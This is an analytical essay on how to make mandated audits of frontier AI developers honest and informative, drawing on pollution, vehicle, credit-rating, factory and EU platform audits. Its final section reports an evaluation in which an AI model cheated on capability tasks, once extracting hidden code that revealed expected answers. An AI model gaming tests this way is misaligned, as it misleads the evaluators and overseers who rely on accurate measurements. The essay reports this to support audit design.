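Nobody knows which of the four changes mattered most, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues expect the effect of each change to depend on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, one known for leniency would win more clients. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has a strong reason to skip some of them.

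Accuracy pay probably had an effect of its own. When it began, the pollution auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so another change at the start of 2010 could explain part of the increase.

A legislature that copied only one part, such as random assignment, would therefore be trying something the experiment did not test. The old safeguards were rotation every three years, the limit of 15 plants and the threat of decertification. They applied to both groups throughout, and they had not prevented widespread lying at the control plants. All three left the plant free to pick its next auditor. Developers in Illinois have the same freedom, and nobody there is required to repeat the auditor's work.

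### Competition for customers

Car inspections provide evidence on the choice of auditor from a much larger number of tests. In New York State, private garages check whether cars meet emissions rules. The state fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

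Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, each extra rival led the station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Police departments, universities and other organisations that tested only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. The effect was also largely confined to pre-2001 models, whose tests were easier for a mechanic to cheat. Both patterns suggest that garages were passing cars to keep customers. New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones, which is a worry for AI audits because almost every auditor will be looking for its first clients.

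The effect was far larger in Chile. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) covers 15 million inspections of older cars in towns where the government decides how many inspection firms may operate. When a competitor entered, the share of cars passing the smog test at the existing firm rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so the firm rejected half as many. The increase began about six months before the rival opened, perhaps because the firm was already building a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution at local monitoring stations then rose by about 20 per cent.

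Firms had also become more lenient in the safety inspection, but traffic accidents did not increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learn about faulty brakes anyway and have their own reasons to repair them or drive carefully. If so, false passes did the most harm where other people suffered the consequences, as they would with weak bioweapons safeguards.

An extra rival had an effect about 70 times as large in Chile as in New York. Barahona and colleagues argue that the results differ because most of the damage happens when a monopoly ends, and New York's stations already had so many rivals that one more made little difference. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where stations also have several competitors, they found almost no effect there either, even though other evidence shows that stations in Santiago cheat. The New York data also fit this explanation,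 since the first nearby rival had about three times the average effect.

Their preferred remedy is to give each area to a single firm, chosen by public tender, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do. Firms would compete for the right to inspect but not for individual drivers. This agrees with Strausz's theoretical argument that a lone certifier has more reason to stay honest. The Chilean evidence also helps separate the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays, which the Gujarat reform changed together. Chilean drivers pay for their own inspections even where there is only one firm, so a lone firm can apparently be much stricter while the auditee pays, as long as the auditee can't go elsewhere.

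That result may not fully apply to AI. A single driver has no leverage over a monopoly inspector, but a frontier developer would be one of its auditor's few clients and could offer the auditor other work.

### When somebody else pays

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often require their suppliers to accept audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The comparison allows for lasting differences between factories, and the brand nearly always decided who would pay. But nobody repeated these audits, so the true number of violations is unknown, and auditors may have missed many whoever paid.

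Credit ratings offer a clear comparison because the two big American agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared both agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave the higher ratings until Standard & Poor's switched. The difference then disappeared because Standard & Poor's raised its ratings.

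Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved an issuer in 1974 about $51,000 a year in interest. The increase occurred only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, so a general change in the agency's methods is an unlikely explanation.

These effects are small compared with the changes in Gujarat and Chile. The studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but payment seems to matter less when the auditee can't also choose the auditor. In the factory audits, the brand was still the customer that the auditing company most needed to keep. A law that changed only who pays, and still let developers choose their auditors, might achieve little.

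The comparison of ratings also can't show that ratings were more accurate when investors paid, and investors have interests of their own. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that raters paid by investors tend to give ratings that suit those investors' existing positions, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated.

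### Rotation and consulting

Auditors seem to become more lenient with familiarity. In the factory audits, Short and colleagues found that teams reported 4 per cent fewer violations when they included somebody who had audited the factory before. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer history at a credit rating agency got better ratings but did not default less often than others. Investors apparently noticed, since they paid less for those companies' bonds.

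Neither study tested a law that forces companies to change audit firms. Gujarat had such a law, and it failed. An auditor in its third and last year with a plant had no future fees to lose there, but it still wanted other plants to hear that it was easy to work with. Rotation also means that each new auditor has to learn the client's business from the start. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where that learning is expensive, as it surely is at a frontier laboratory.

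A reasonable compromise would be to assign an audit firm to a developer for perhaps four years and replace some of the individual auditors halfway through. Neither side could end or renew the assignment, so the firm would have no next contract to lose. The firm could still hope to sell the developer consulting work, and its staff could hope for jobs there, so the law would need to require a waiting period before either.

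Consulting matters because it can be worth far more to an auditor than the audit itself. A New York garage earned at most $27 from an emissions test, while the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend about $2,200 a year on service and repairs, so almost all of what the garage stood to lose by failing the car was repair business. Short and colleagues cite Pierce and Toffel, who found that inspectors with lucrative opportunities to sell other services were more lenient. This evidence supports limits on consulting for audit clients, despite Strausz's objection.

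In the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, Congress limited the consulting that financial auditors could do for their audit clients. It did not require companies to rotate audit firms, though three former heads of the US securities regulator supported this. Illinois's ban on financial interests between auditor and client may not cover a contract for advice. A total ban on consulting could drive scarce experts out of auditing, because advising developers may pay better. A ban on advising the same developer during the audit and for two years before and after it would drive out fewer experts and remove most of the conflict of interest.

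### Other ways to pay for AI audits

Philanthropists and AI developers now fund most organisations that assess AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that competition for developers' contracts could turn audits into "rubber stamping". Their alternatives include payment by insurers or business customers, pools run by a regulator and levies on the industry. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is so little evidence of how well each works.

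Developers can put pressure on outside evaluators through access as well as fees. They grant access voluntarily, so an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may not be allowed to test the next model. A charity that takes no money from developers faces this pressure too. Changing who pays auditors will therefore not make them independent unless the law also gives them a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

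The option closest to the Gujarat reform is for a regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a common pool. The regulator would keep a list of qualified firms, remove those with conflicts of interest and draw one for each developer. A levy on developers would fund the pool, and the money should be easy to find. A $5 million audit would cost 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois covers. If six developers had revenue of $5 billion each, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $30 million a year. Setting a fee that covers honest work would be harder, and auditors would need back-checks even if the fee were generous. An industry body shouldn't run the pool, because the developers would then be choosing their auditors collectively.

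The shortage of experts is a more serious objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Firms also specialise. Apollo mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Drawing an auditor from the whole list could therefore assign specialists in biological risk to test a model for deception.

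But assignment doesn't require more experts than the present system. The regulator could draw auditors at random for each specialism, or appoint a group of firms that covers all of them. If only one firm is qualified, the regulator can appoint it directly. The choice would no longer be random, but the developer still couldn't dismiss the firm for a critical report. The Chilean evidence suggests protection from dismissal may matter more than having several auditors to choose from.

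Developers may also object that they must decide whom to trust with their secrets. But companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts. Brundage and colleagues propose that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. METR has read a developer's unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

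A developer should still be able to reject an auditor for a good reason, such as current work for a competitor. Allowing rejections without a reason would partly restore the developer's choice. Suppose one of five qualified auditors is lenient. A random draw picks that auditor 20 per cent of the time. If the developer can strike one name before the draw, the chance rises to 25 per cent. If it can instead refuse the first auditor drawn and get another, the chance rises to 40 per cent.

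Insurers seem well placed to pay for audits because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, and Brundage and colleagues call them "natural principals" for auditing. Insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories when it began. But an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it covers. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $20 billion, the insurer bears 2.5 per cent of the damage. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks. A developer could also look for an insurer that demands an easy audit. Insurer payment seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses such as data breaches than to catastrophic risk.

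Business customers also have little reason to pay for tests of dangers to outsiders. A bank that has built its systems around a model may not welcome bad news about it, just as an investor may not welcome bad news about a bond they already own.

Government evaluators don't risk losing a client when they report a failure. In California, state officials rejected cars at more than twice the rate of private garages, according to a study that Barahona and colleagues cite. The SAFE AI Act would require the government to hire AI expertise, and the UK's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, shows that this is possible on some scale.

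Public inspectors can also fail, and Gujarat introduced private audits because people thought its inspectors were failing. A government that uses the models, or wants its own companies to lead the world, may also prefer not to find problems. Government staff might do the most good by repeating a sample of private auditors' work, since this needs fewer people than doing every audit and makes it harder for either group to hide a serious lapse.

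### Can anyone back-check a judgement?

That proposal depends on whether an AI audit can be repeated. In Gujarat, a college could return to the same pipe within days, use the same method and compare the two readings, and the law had already set the limit. Even numerical tests can be open to cheating. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits for cars, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. But if a second reading is possible, an independent inspector can at least catch a false one.

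AI tests are currently much harder to repeat than the emissions tests in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators often rely on private prompts and poorly documented settings, that small differences in method can substantially change the results, and that developers sometimes update a model during a test. The law could remove some of these obstacles by requiring developers to keep an unchanged copy of the tested model, the test settings and full records. A repeat test could then be more exact than one in Gujarat, where a plant's emissions varied from day to day.

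Chance would still cause some disagreement. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of attempts, about 13 per cent of honest auditors who make 100 attempts will see no misbehaviour. Auditors can reduce this disagreement by running more attempts.

However, much of what an Illinois auditor must decide is a matter of judgement. A second team can easily check the date and score of a promised test, but two competent and honest teams may disagree about whether a deviation was "material" or whether a safeguard is adequate.

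Suppose that one auditor in ten slants its findings, and that back-checks contradict 90 per cent of those auditors. If back-checks also contradict 5 per cent of honest auditors, as they might for a simple measurement, then two-thirds of the contradicted auditors are dishonest. If honest experts disagree 30 per cent of the time, only a quarter of the contradicted auditors are dishonest. Before they punish anyone for a mismatch, regulators should therefore give several honest teams the same evidence and measure how often they agree.

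Paying auditors for accuracy would be the riskiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. An auditor taking a chemical reading can best match the back-check by measuring carefully, but one making a judgement may do better by guessing what the checker will think. An auditor who noticed an unfamiliar danger could then lose money by reporting it. Assigning auditors and paying them adequate fees don't create this problem, because neither requires anyone to score the auditor's opinion.

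Regulators may be able to test auditors' judgement without relying on a second opinion. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could arrange for a developer to remove a required test record from the files, or to supply a copy of a model with a known flaw, so that the regulator would know in advance what the auditor should find.

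## What the auditor checks: procedures or results

An honest audit can leave every model as dangerous as before because its criteria may have little to do with safety, even if a regulator assigns the auditor, pays a fair fee and repeats a sample of the work. For example, an auditor asked whether a company's risk committee meets every quarter can read the minutes and truthfully report that it does.

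The benefit of a process audit is roughly a product:

share of dangerous flaws prevented = increase in how often staff follow the procedure × share of flaws the procedure catches

Suppose a developer runs the tests its rules require on 70 per cent of its models, and the prospect of an audit raises this to 95 per cent. The audit then prevents a tenth of dangerous flaws if the tests catch 40 per cent of them, but only one in 200 if the tests catch 2 per cent. The auditor's report would be the same in both cases. In Illinois, where each developer writes its own framework, nobody has to measure how many flaws the tests catch.

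### How procedures come loose from the work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt departments, plans and rules, and keep them even when they do little, because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. A school, for example, keeps careful records of its teachers' qualifications and its pupils' timetables but seldom inspects what happens in the classroom. Sociologists call this gap between formal structure and daily practice "decoupling". It lets staff work as they see fit while the formal structure satisfies funders and regulators, which gives everyone a reason not to inspect the work too closely.

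Decoupling should be most common where results are hard to measure. A factory that makes faulty bolts soon hears from its customers, even if its paperwork is good. An AI developer could go for years without a catastrophe whether its safeguards were excellent or useless, so its results, like a school's, are hard to measure.

Michael Power, an accounting professor, applied a similar idea to auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors can't redo all of an organisation's work, so they check its system for checking itself. The organisation must then produce records for them to read. It may set up an office to do this and keep the auditor away from everyone else. Or staff may put more of their effort into whatever leaves a record, which Power called "colonisation". An audit could then increase risk at an AI laboratory by leading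 researchers to run tests that give tidy scores instead of searching for unfamiliar dangers.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how courts treat such procedures. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination but left employers unsure how to comply, and many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of these structures that an employer had not discriminated. If courts treated AI audits the same way, a developer sued after an accident could offer a favourable process audit as evidence of reasonable care, which would reduce its legal risk without reducing the risk to anyone else.

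None of this shows that most procedures are empty. A grievance office can help a mistreated employee, and requiring two people to approve a release can stop a reckless one. But the theories do suggest that an auditor could usefully ask whether anyone outside the compliance office has ever acted differently because of a procedure.

### The Digital Services Act audits

For three years, the European Union has required audits of some companies that depend on algorithms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor rates the company's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and recommends changes wherever the rating isn't fully positive. The company must publish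 the report and a reply explaining which recommendations it will carry out and why it rejects any others.

On paper, this audit is stronger than the Illinois one. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data, and the auditor must have technical expertise. The Act also restricts the auditor's consulting for the same company in the year before and the year after the audit. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

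Articles 34 and 35 are the closest equivalent to a developer's safety framework. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as harm to minors, elections or public health. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable and effective measures to reduce them. Neither duty has a settled benchmark.

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Albert reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors mostly checked only procedures under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. They checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and listed a safeguard for each risk it identified.

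For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. Albert points out that they did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed. That would have required them to decide what counts as a critical impact.

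Auditors in the second round showed the same preference for what is easy to check. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Of these, 87 per cent received a fully positive rating on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, but only 30 per cent received one on the duty to reduce the risks. In many of their comments on the second duty, the auditors again asked for better documentation and more formal controls.

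### Who decides what the law means

To judge whether a platform acted "without undue delay", an auditor must decide how long a delay is undue. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel expected the audit reports to contain such decisions. He found that the "audit criteria" in EY's audit of Facebook usually repeated the text of the law, sometimes with "management's definition" of a vague term. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel could not find anywhere in the report where EY told Meta that its reading of the law was wrong.

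Facebook defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours for certain complaints. The Act also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal material. Facebook took this to mean at least seven violations in a year, after which it restricted the user for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts these definitions can check only whether Facebook kept to them. The reports did make the definitions public, so regulators and critics can now dispute them.

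The Act also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this choice and kept returning users to the profiled feed. EY raised no objection. Holznagel thinks this was because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

The auditors have a reasonable defence. Accountants normally test a company's statements against criteria set by someone else. A private firm that interpreted the law for its own clients would also gain a power that most people would rather leave to courts and regulators. Holznagel welcomes competing interpretations as a way to work out what the law requires. But a client could then choose the auditor whose interpretation it liked, so it seems safer for a regulator to write the criteria.

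Some evidence suggests that this changes what companies measure themselves against. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these companies, published guidelines on protecting minors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that by the third round, in late 2026, most companies were comparing their child-protection procedures with the guidelines. They had no official standard for this in earlier rounds. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports still don't show whether users are safe.

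### What the auditors left out

Where the Commission was already investigating a platform, many auditors declined to give a conclusion. EY did so on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG on six for TikTok. EY explained that the Commission might hold important evidence that EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes the big accounting firms had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

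Holznagel finds no legal basis for these gaps. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY could have examined the available evidence and stated what it found. In any audit, others may know things the auditor doesn't. If an investigation excuses a company from part of its audit, auditors will also check less at the companies that regulators most suspect.

In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In July 2026 it accused TikTok of failing to protect minors (MediaPost, *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026). The same month it objected to endless scrolling and other addictive features of Facebook and Instagram (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate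 Digital Services Act*, 2026). The audit reports gave the public no independent view of these problems, though the auditors might not have found them even if they had reached a conclusion.

An Illinois auditor might also withhold a conclusion if the Attorney General were investigating the developer. The Illinois Act should prevent this, because it requires the auditor to state whether the company substantially complied. But the DSA also requires auditors to assess compliance, and by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice of withholding conclusions.

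The most important gap for AI is in the auditing of the algorithms themselves. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", saying that algorithms may not always work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. As Holznagel argues, the possibility that an algorithm won't work as intended is a reason to examine it.

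EY did inspect the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system, the software that chooses which videos to suggest, and confirmed that the main factors matched those YouTube had published. Users can learn from this check that the published description is accurate, but not whether the system leads teenagers towards videos about self-harm.

The detailed EU rules partly allow this, because they require tests of algorithms only when the auditor has "reasonable doubts". Holznagel replies that journalists, researchers and whistleblowers had already supplied plenty of grounds for doubt. The rule also gives auditors a reason not to look very hard, since they will then have fewer doubts. A law on AI audits could avoid this by requiring a minimum set of tests every year.

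### X and its two auditors

X, formerly Twitter, was the only one of the first 19 services to receive a negative rating on its risk duties. Its auditor was FTI Consulting, an advisory firm outside the big accounting networks. FTI gave its conclusions even though the Commission had been investigating X's risk management since December 2023.

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) describes X's measures as ineffective in reducing systemic risks. X judged its safeguards by how much forbidden content users reported after its own systems had missed it, and FTI could find no other measure of whether the safeguards worked. FTI also tried the product and found that X's tool for reporting illegal content worked worldwide, although X had said it was available only in the EU. In some areas FTI collected less evidence than it wanted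 because X regarded the information as commercially sensitive or legally privileged.

X made some of the smaller changes. Its reply, the *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), describes a repaired contact page and a clearer explanation of its recommender systems. X refused to carry out the recommendations on risk assessment, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently from FTI. It also planned no stronger age checks, partly because it considered its existing measures proportionate for a service with few minors.

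X hired BDO for the next audit. BDO belonged to the industry group that advised silence during investigations. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including those on assessing and reducing risk. BDO checked only the design of X's procedures for 14 others, because no relevant event had occurred that year. It rated the remaining 51 positive, some with comments. BDO's overall opinion was negative only because it had reached no conclusion on the ten provisions under investigation.

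The two auditors disagreed on one important duty that the Commission was not investigating at X, the Article 28(1) requirement that platforms protect minors. FTI rated X negative, mainly because children could lie about their age, while BDO rated X favourably a year later. X may have improved its protections, or BDO may have applied a lower standard. Readers can't easily tell which, because BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting the law and developing the benchmarks.

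This looks like opinion shopping, though X hasn't admitted to it and may have had other reasons. Albert notes that X could expect BDO to withhold its opinion on the disputed duties. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The Act limited what X could gain from the change, because FTI's report had to be published and is still public. In its report, BDO also disclaims responsibility to anyone except X, as far as the law permits. Such a clause reduces what an auditor stands to lose from a false pass.

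Even FTI appears to have wrongly passed X on one point. In July 2024 the Commission told X that, in its preliminary view, X's public database of advertisements broke the law. Six weeks later FTI judged the database compliant, although it thought the search function might be impractical. The European Commission (2025) later found that the database did break the law. X had cited an independent audit's conclusions in its defence, but the Commission, unlike the judges in Edelman's study who deferred to grievance procedures, did not defer to them. Albert puts the fine for this and two other breaches at €120 million.

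One of those breaches shows how much a process audit and an inspection of results can differ. Article 25 forbids designs that deceive users. FTI criticised X for having no established, repeatable process to identify deceptive designs, and recommended staff education, focus groups and quality checks. The Commission objected to a specific design, the "verified" checkmark. On Twitter the checkmark had shown that an account was authentic, but X changed its meaning. X could have followed all of FTI's advice on process and still kept the checkmark.

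### Signs that the audits had an effect

Auditors gave 18 of the first 19 services an adverse or qualified report, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. In an adverse report, the auditor concludes that the company failed to comply, while in a qualified one, the auditor concludes that it complied except with particular duties. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors passed nearly every factory.

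But the overall result is a crude measure, because a single negative rating makes the whole opinion negative. If a company had 75 duties and an independent 4 per cent chance of failing each one, it would get a negative opinion in about 95 per cent of audits. A broken contact form counts as much as a failure to protect children. If almost every company fails, failing carries little stigma, and customers can't use the result to tell a careful company from a reckless one.

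In *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, Bertuzzi (2024) reports that a Commission official considered the first round of audits by and large a success and thought many companies were already correcting themselves. One reason to take this judgement seriously is that the official had seen reports that the public had not. But the Commission had also designed the detailed audit rules, so it had an interest in their success.

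Compact's contributors, who had worked with most of the platforms, saw compliance teams grow and boards pay more attention to the law. They also saw companies delay new features in Europe under this and other EU laws. A delay can reduce risk if engineers use the time to fix something. More compliance staff could mean better safeguards or the record-keeping office that Power described.

Ratings improved in the second round. KPMG found that the share of negative ratings on individual duties fell from 11 to 6 per cent, while positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. Negative ratings on recommender systems disappeared. Some of the improvement is probably real, since companies had a list of faults and a year to fix them. The auditors also became harsher on some duties. Negative ratings on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported rose from 15 to 43 per cent.

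But KPMG's totals leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion, which can make progress look greater than it was. Suppose a company fails six of 60 duties, and the next year its auditor gives no conclusion on those six. Its share of negative ratings falls from 10 per cent to zero, even if nothing has changed. This is partly what happened at X. The second round also included four new services. KPMG also had an interest in the result because it audited some of the platforms itself.

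The best evidence that an auditor can criticize a client and keep its business comes from Pornhub. Its auditor, FTI, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025, and Pornhub kept FTI for the following year. FTI gave it the same rating in 2026, after Pornhub had again refused to check ages across its whole site. Pornhub argued that the checks would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites, but FTI rejected the argument. The two critical audits did not persuade Pornhub to introduce the checks.

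### ChatGPT joins the system

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. If OpenAI then gets as much time to complete its first audit as the first platforms did, that audit will be due around January 2028, when the Illinois duty begins.

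It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. In many conversations, ChatGPT never searches the web. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

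If ChatGPT's auditor copied EY's disclaimer and gave no opinion on algorithmic systems, the audit would leave out nearly everything that makes the product risky. The auditor could confirm that OpenAI had written a risk assessment and that users could find a complaints form, without examining how the model responds to a suicidal teenager. The Commission could prevent this by stating, before OpenAI hires an auditor, that the audit must include testing the model's answers.

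The DSA also covers different dangers from the Illinois law. Its systemic risks include harm to public health and public security, but it wasn't written to test whether a model can escape control or help somebody make a weapon. Illinois officials would therefore learn little about catastrophic risk from a good DSA audit of ChatGPT, though it would show whether an auditor can examine a frontier developer's product in depth.

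### Audited procedures that changed results

Financial accounting offers a better test of whether process audits can work, because researchers can compare companies' controls with their later accounts. Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires listed American companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and the larger ones must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. A typical control prevents the employee who approves a payment from also recording it.

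Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size threshold for compliance. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could postpone compliance, while slightly larger ones had to comply from late 2004. Companies near the threshold were otherwise similar, so differences that appeared between them probably came from the rule. Iliev found that companies subject to Section 404 reported their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, so the process audit did change the result. They also paid more for their audits, and the market value of small companies fell on balance, apparently because investors thought the process audit cost more than it was worth.

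Fixing control weaknesses seems to matter more than reporting them. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found in a 2008 study that when auditors confirmed a company had fixed earlier control weaknesses, its accounting quality improved compared with companies that hadn't fixed theirs. Reporting a weakness that nobody fixes is unlikely to help investors much, beyond warning them.

Auditors and managers also miss many weaknesses, or fail to report them. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses at the time of the errors. Section 404 is therefore useful but far from reliable, even though accountants have long experience with financial controls.

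The firm that audits a company's controls under Section 404 normally audits its accounts too, so it examines both the controls and the figures they produce. If the figures are wrong, the auditor has good reason to doubt the controls. An AI auditor in Illinois may not have that second source of evidence, because it might read a testing policy without ever testing a model.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for management systems, which cover how companies set goals, assign responsibility, keep records and correct mistakes. Its environmental standard, ISO 14001, sets no limit on pollution. A company hires an outside certifier to check that it has the required system, so the certificate depends almost entirely on procedure.

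Even so, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others. The study covered more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, and accounted for each plant's earlier emissions and compliance record. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions. The finding is probably the most encouraging one for process audits, because it suggests that requiring managers to plan and keep records can lead them to fix problems.

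This finding may not carry over to a mandate. The plants volunteered, and managers who already intended to cut pollution had more reason to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, but no statistical adjustment can fully capture what managers intend. Illinois will audit every large developer, including any that regards the audit as a nuisance. The plants also had to meet government limits on emissions, which gave their managers a measurable target. A developer has no comparable figure for the chance that its model will help somebody make a weapon.

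The results for safety at work are weaker. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. Injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not. The standard is meant to make products consistent, not workplaces safe, so a small effect isn't surprising. The result suggests that a well-documented management system won't make a workplace much safer unless it is designed to. Companies that adopted the standard also survived longer and grew faster, which may mean that good managers were more likely to adopt it.

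These studies support process audits where people already know which procedures prevent the harm and can later see whether it happened. Parts of AI safety come fairly close to meeting both conditions. Security engineers know that limiting how many people can copy model weights makes theft harder, and an auditor can hire specialists to attempt a theft. A laboratory can also send harmless fake attacks through its monitoring system and count how many the system catches. For such safeguards, an auditor can check the procedure and sample its results at a modest cost.

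It is much less clear which procedures would stop a model from deceiving its developer. In that case, an auditor could start with past decisions. If a developer has promised in its framework to hold back dangerous models, the auditor could choose several releases at random and follow each one from the first test result to the final approval, asking who saw the result and what they changed. If the procedure has delayed or altered some releases, it evidently affects the developer's decisions. If it has never changed anything in 20 releases, all 20 models may have been safe, or the procedure may be unable to stop a dangerous one. The auditor would have to test the models to find out which.

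## Whether today's AI tests can detect danger

A test helps an auditor only if a dangerous model would probably do worse on it than a safe one. The pollution auditors in Gujarat could rely on chemical tests, which gave results close to the truth when samples were taken honestly. Auditors of AI models have no comparable test for most of the dangers that worry legislators. Even an honest, well-paid auditor whom the developer can't dismiss may therefore pass a dangerous model.

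Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical test that can err by failing a safe system or passing a faulty one. The law influences which error is more common by setting what the auditor presumes at the start. If the auditor presumes that a model is safe, a short and careless test favours the developer, because it will rarely find anything. If the auditor presumes danger, the same test is not enough for the model to pass, so the developer has a reason to allow a longer one.

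### What makes a test informative

A useful test measures the danger the auditor cares about, gives results that hold outside the test, and produces much the same results when repeated.

A model's abilities are hard to measure when it can cheat on the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.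 It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, basing this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

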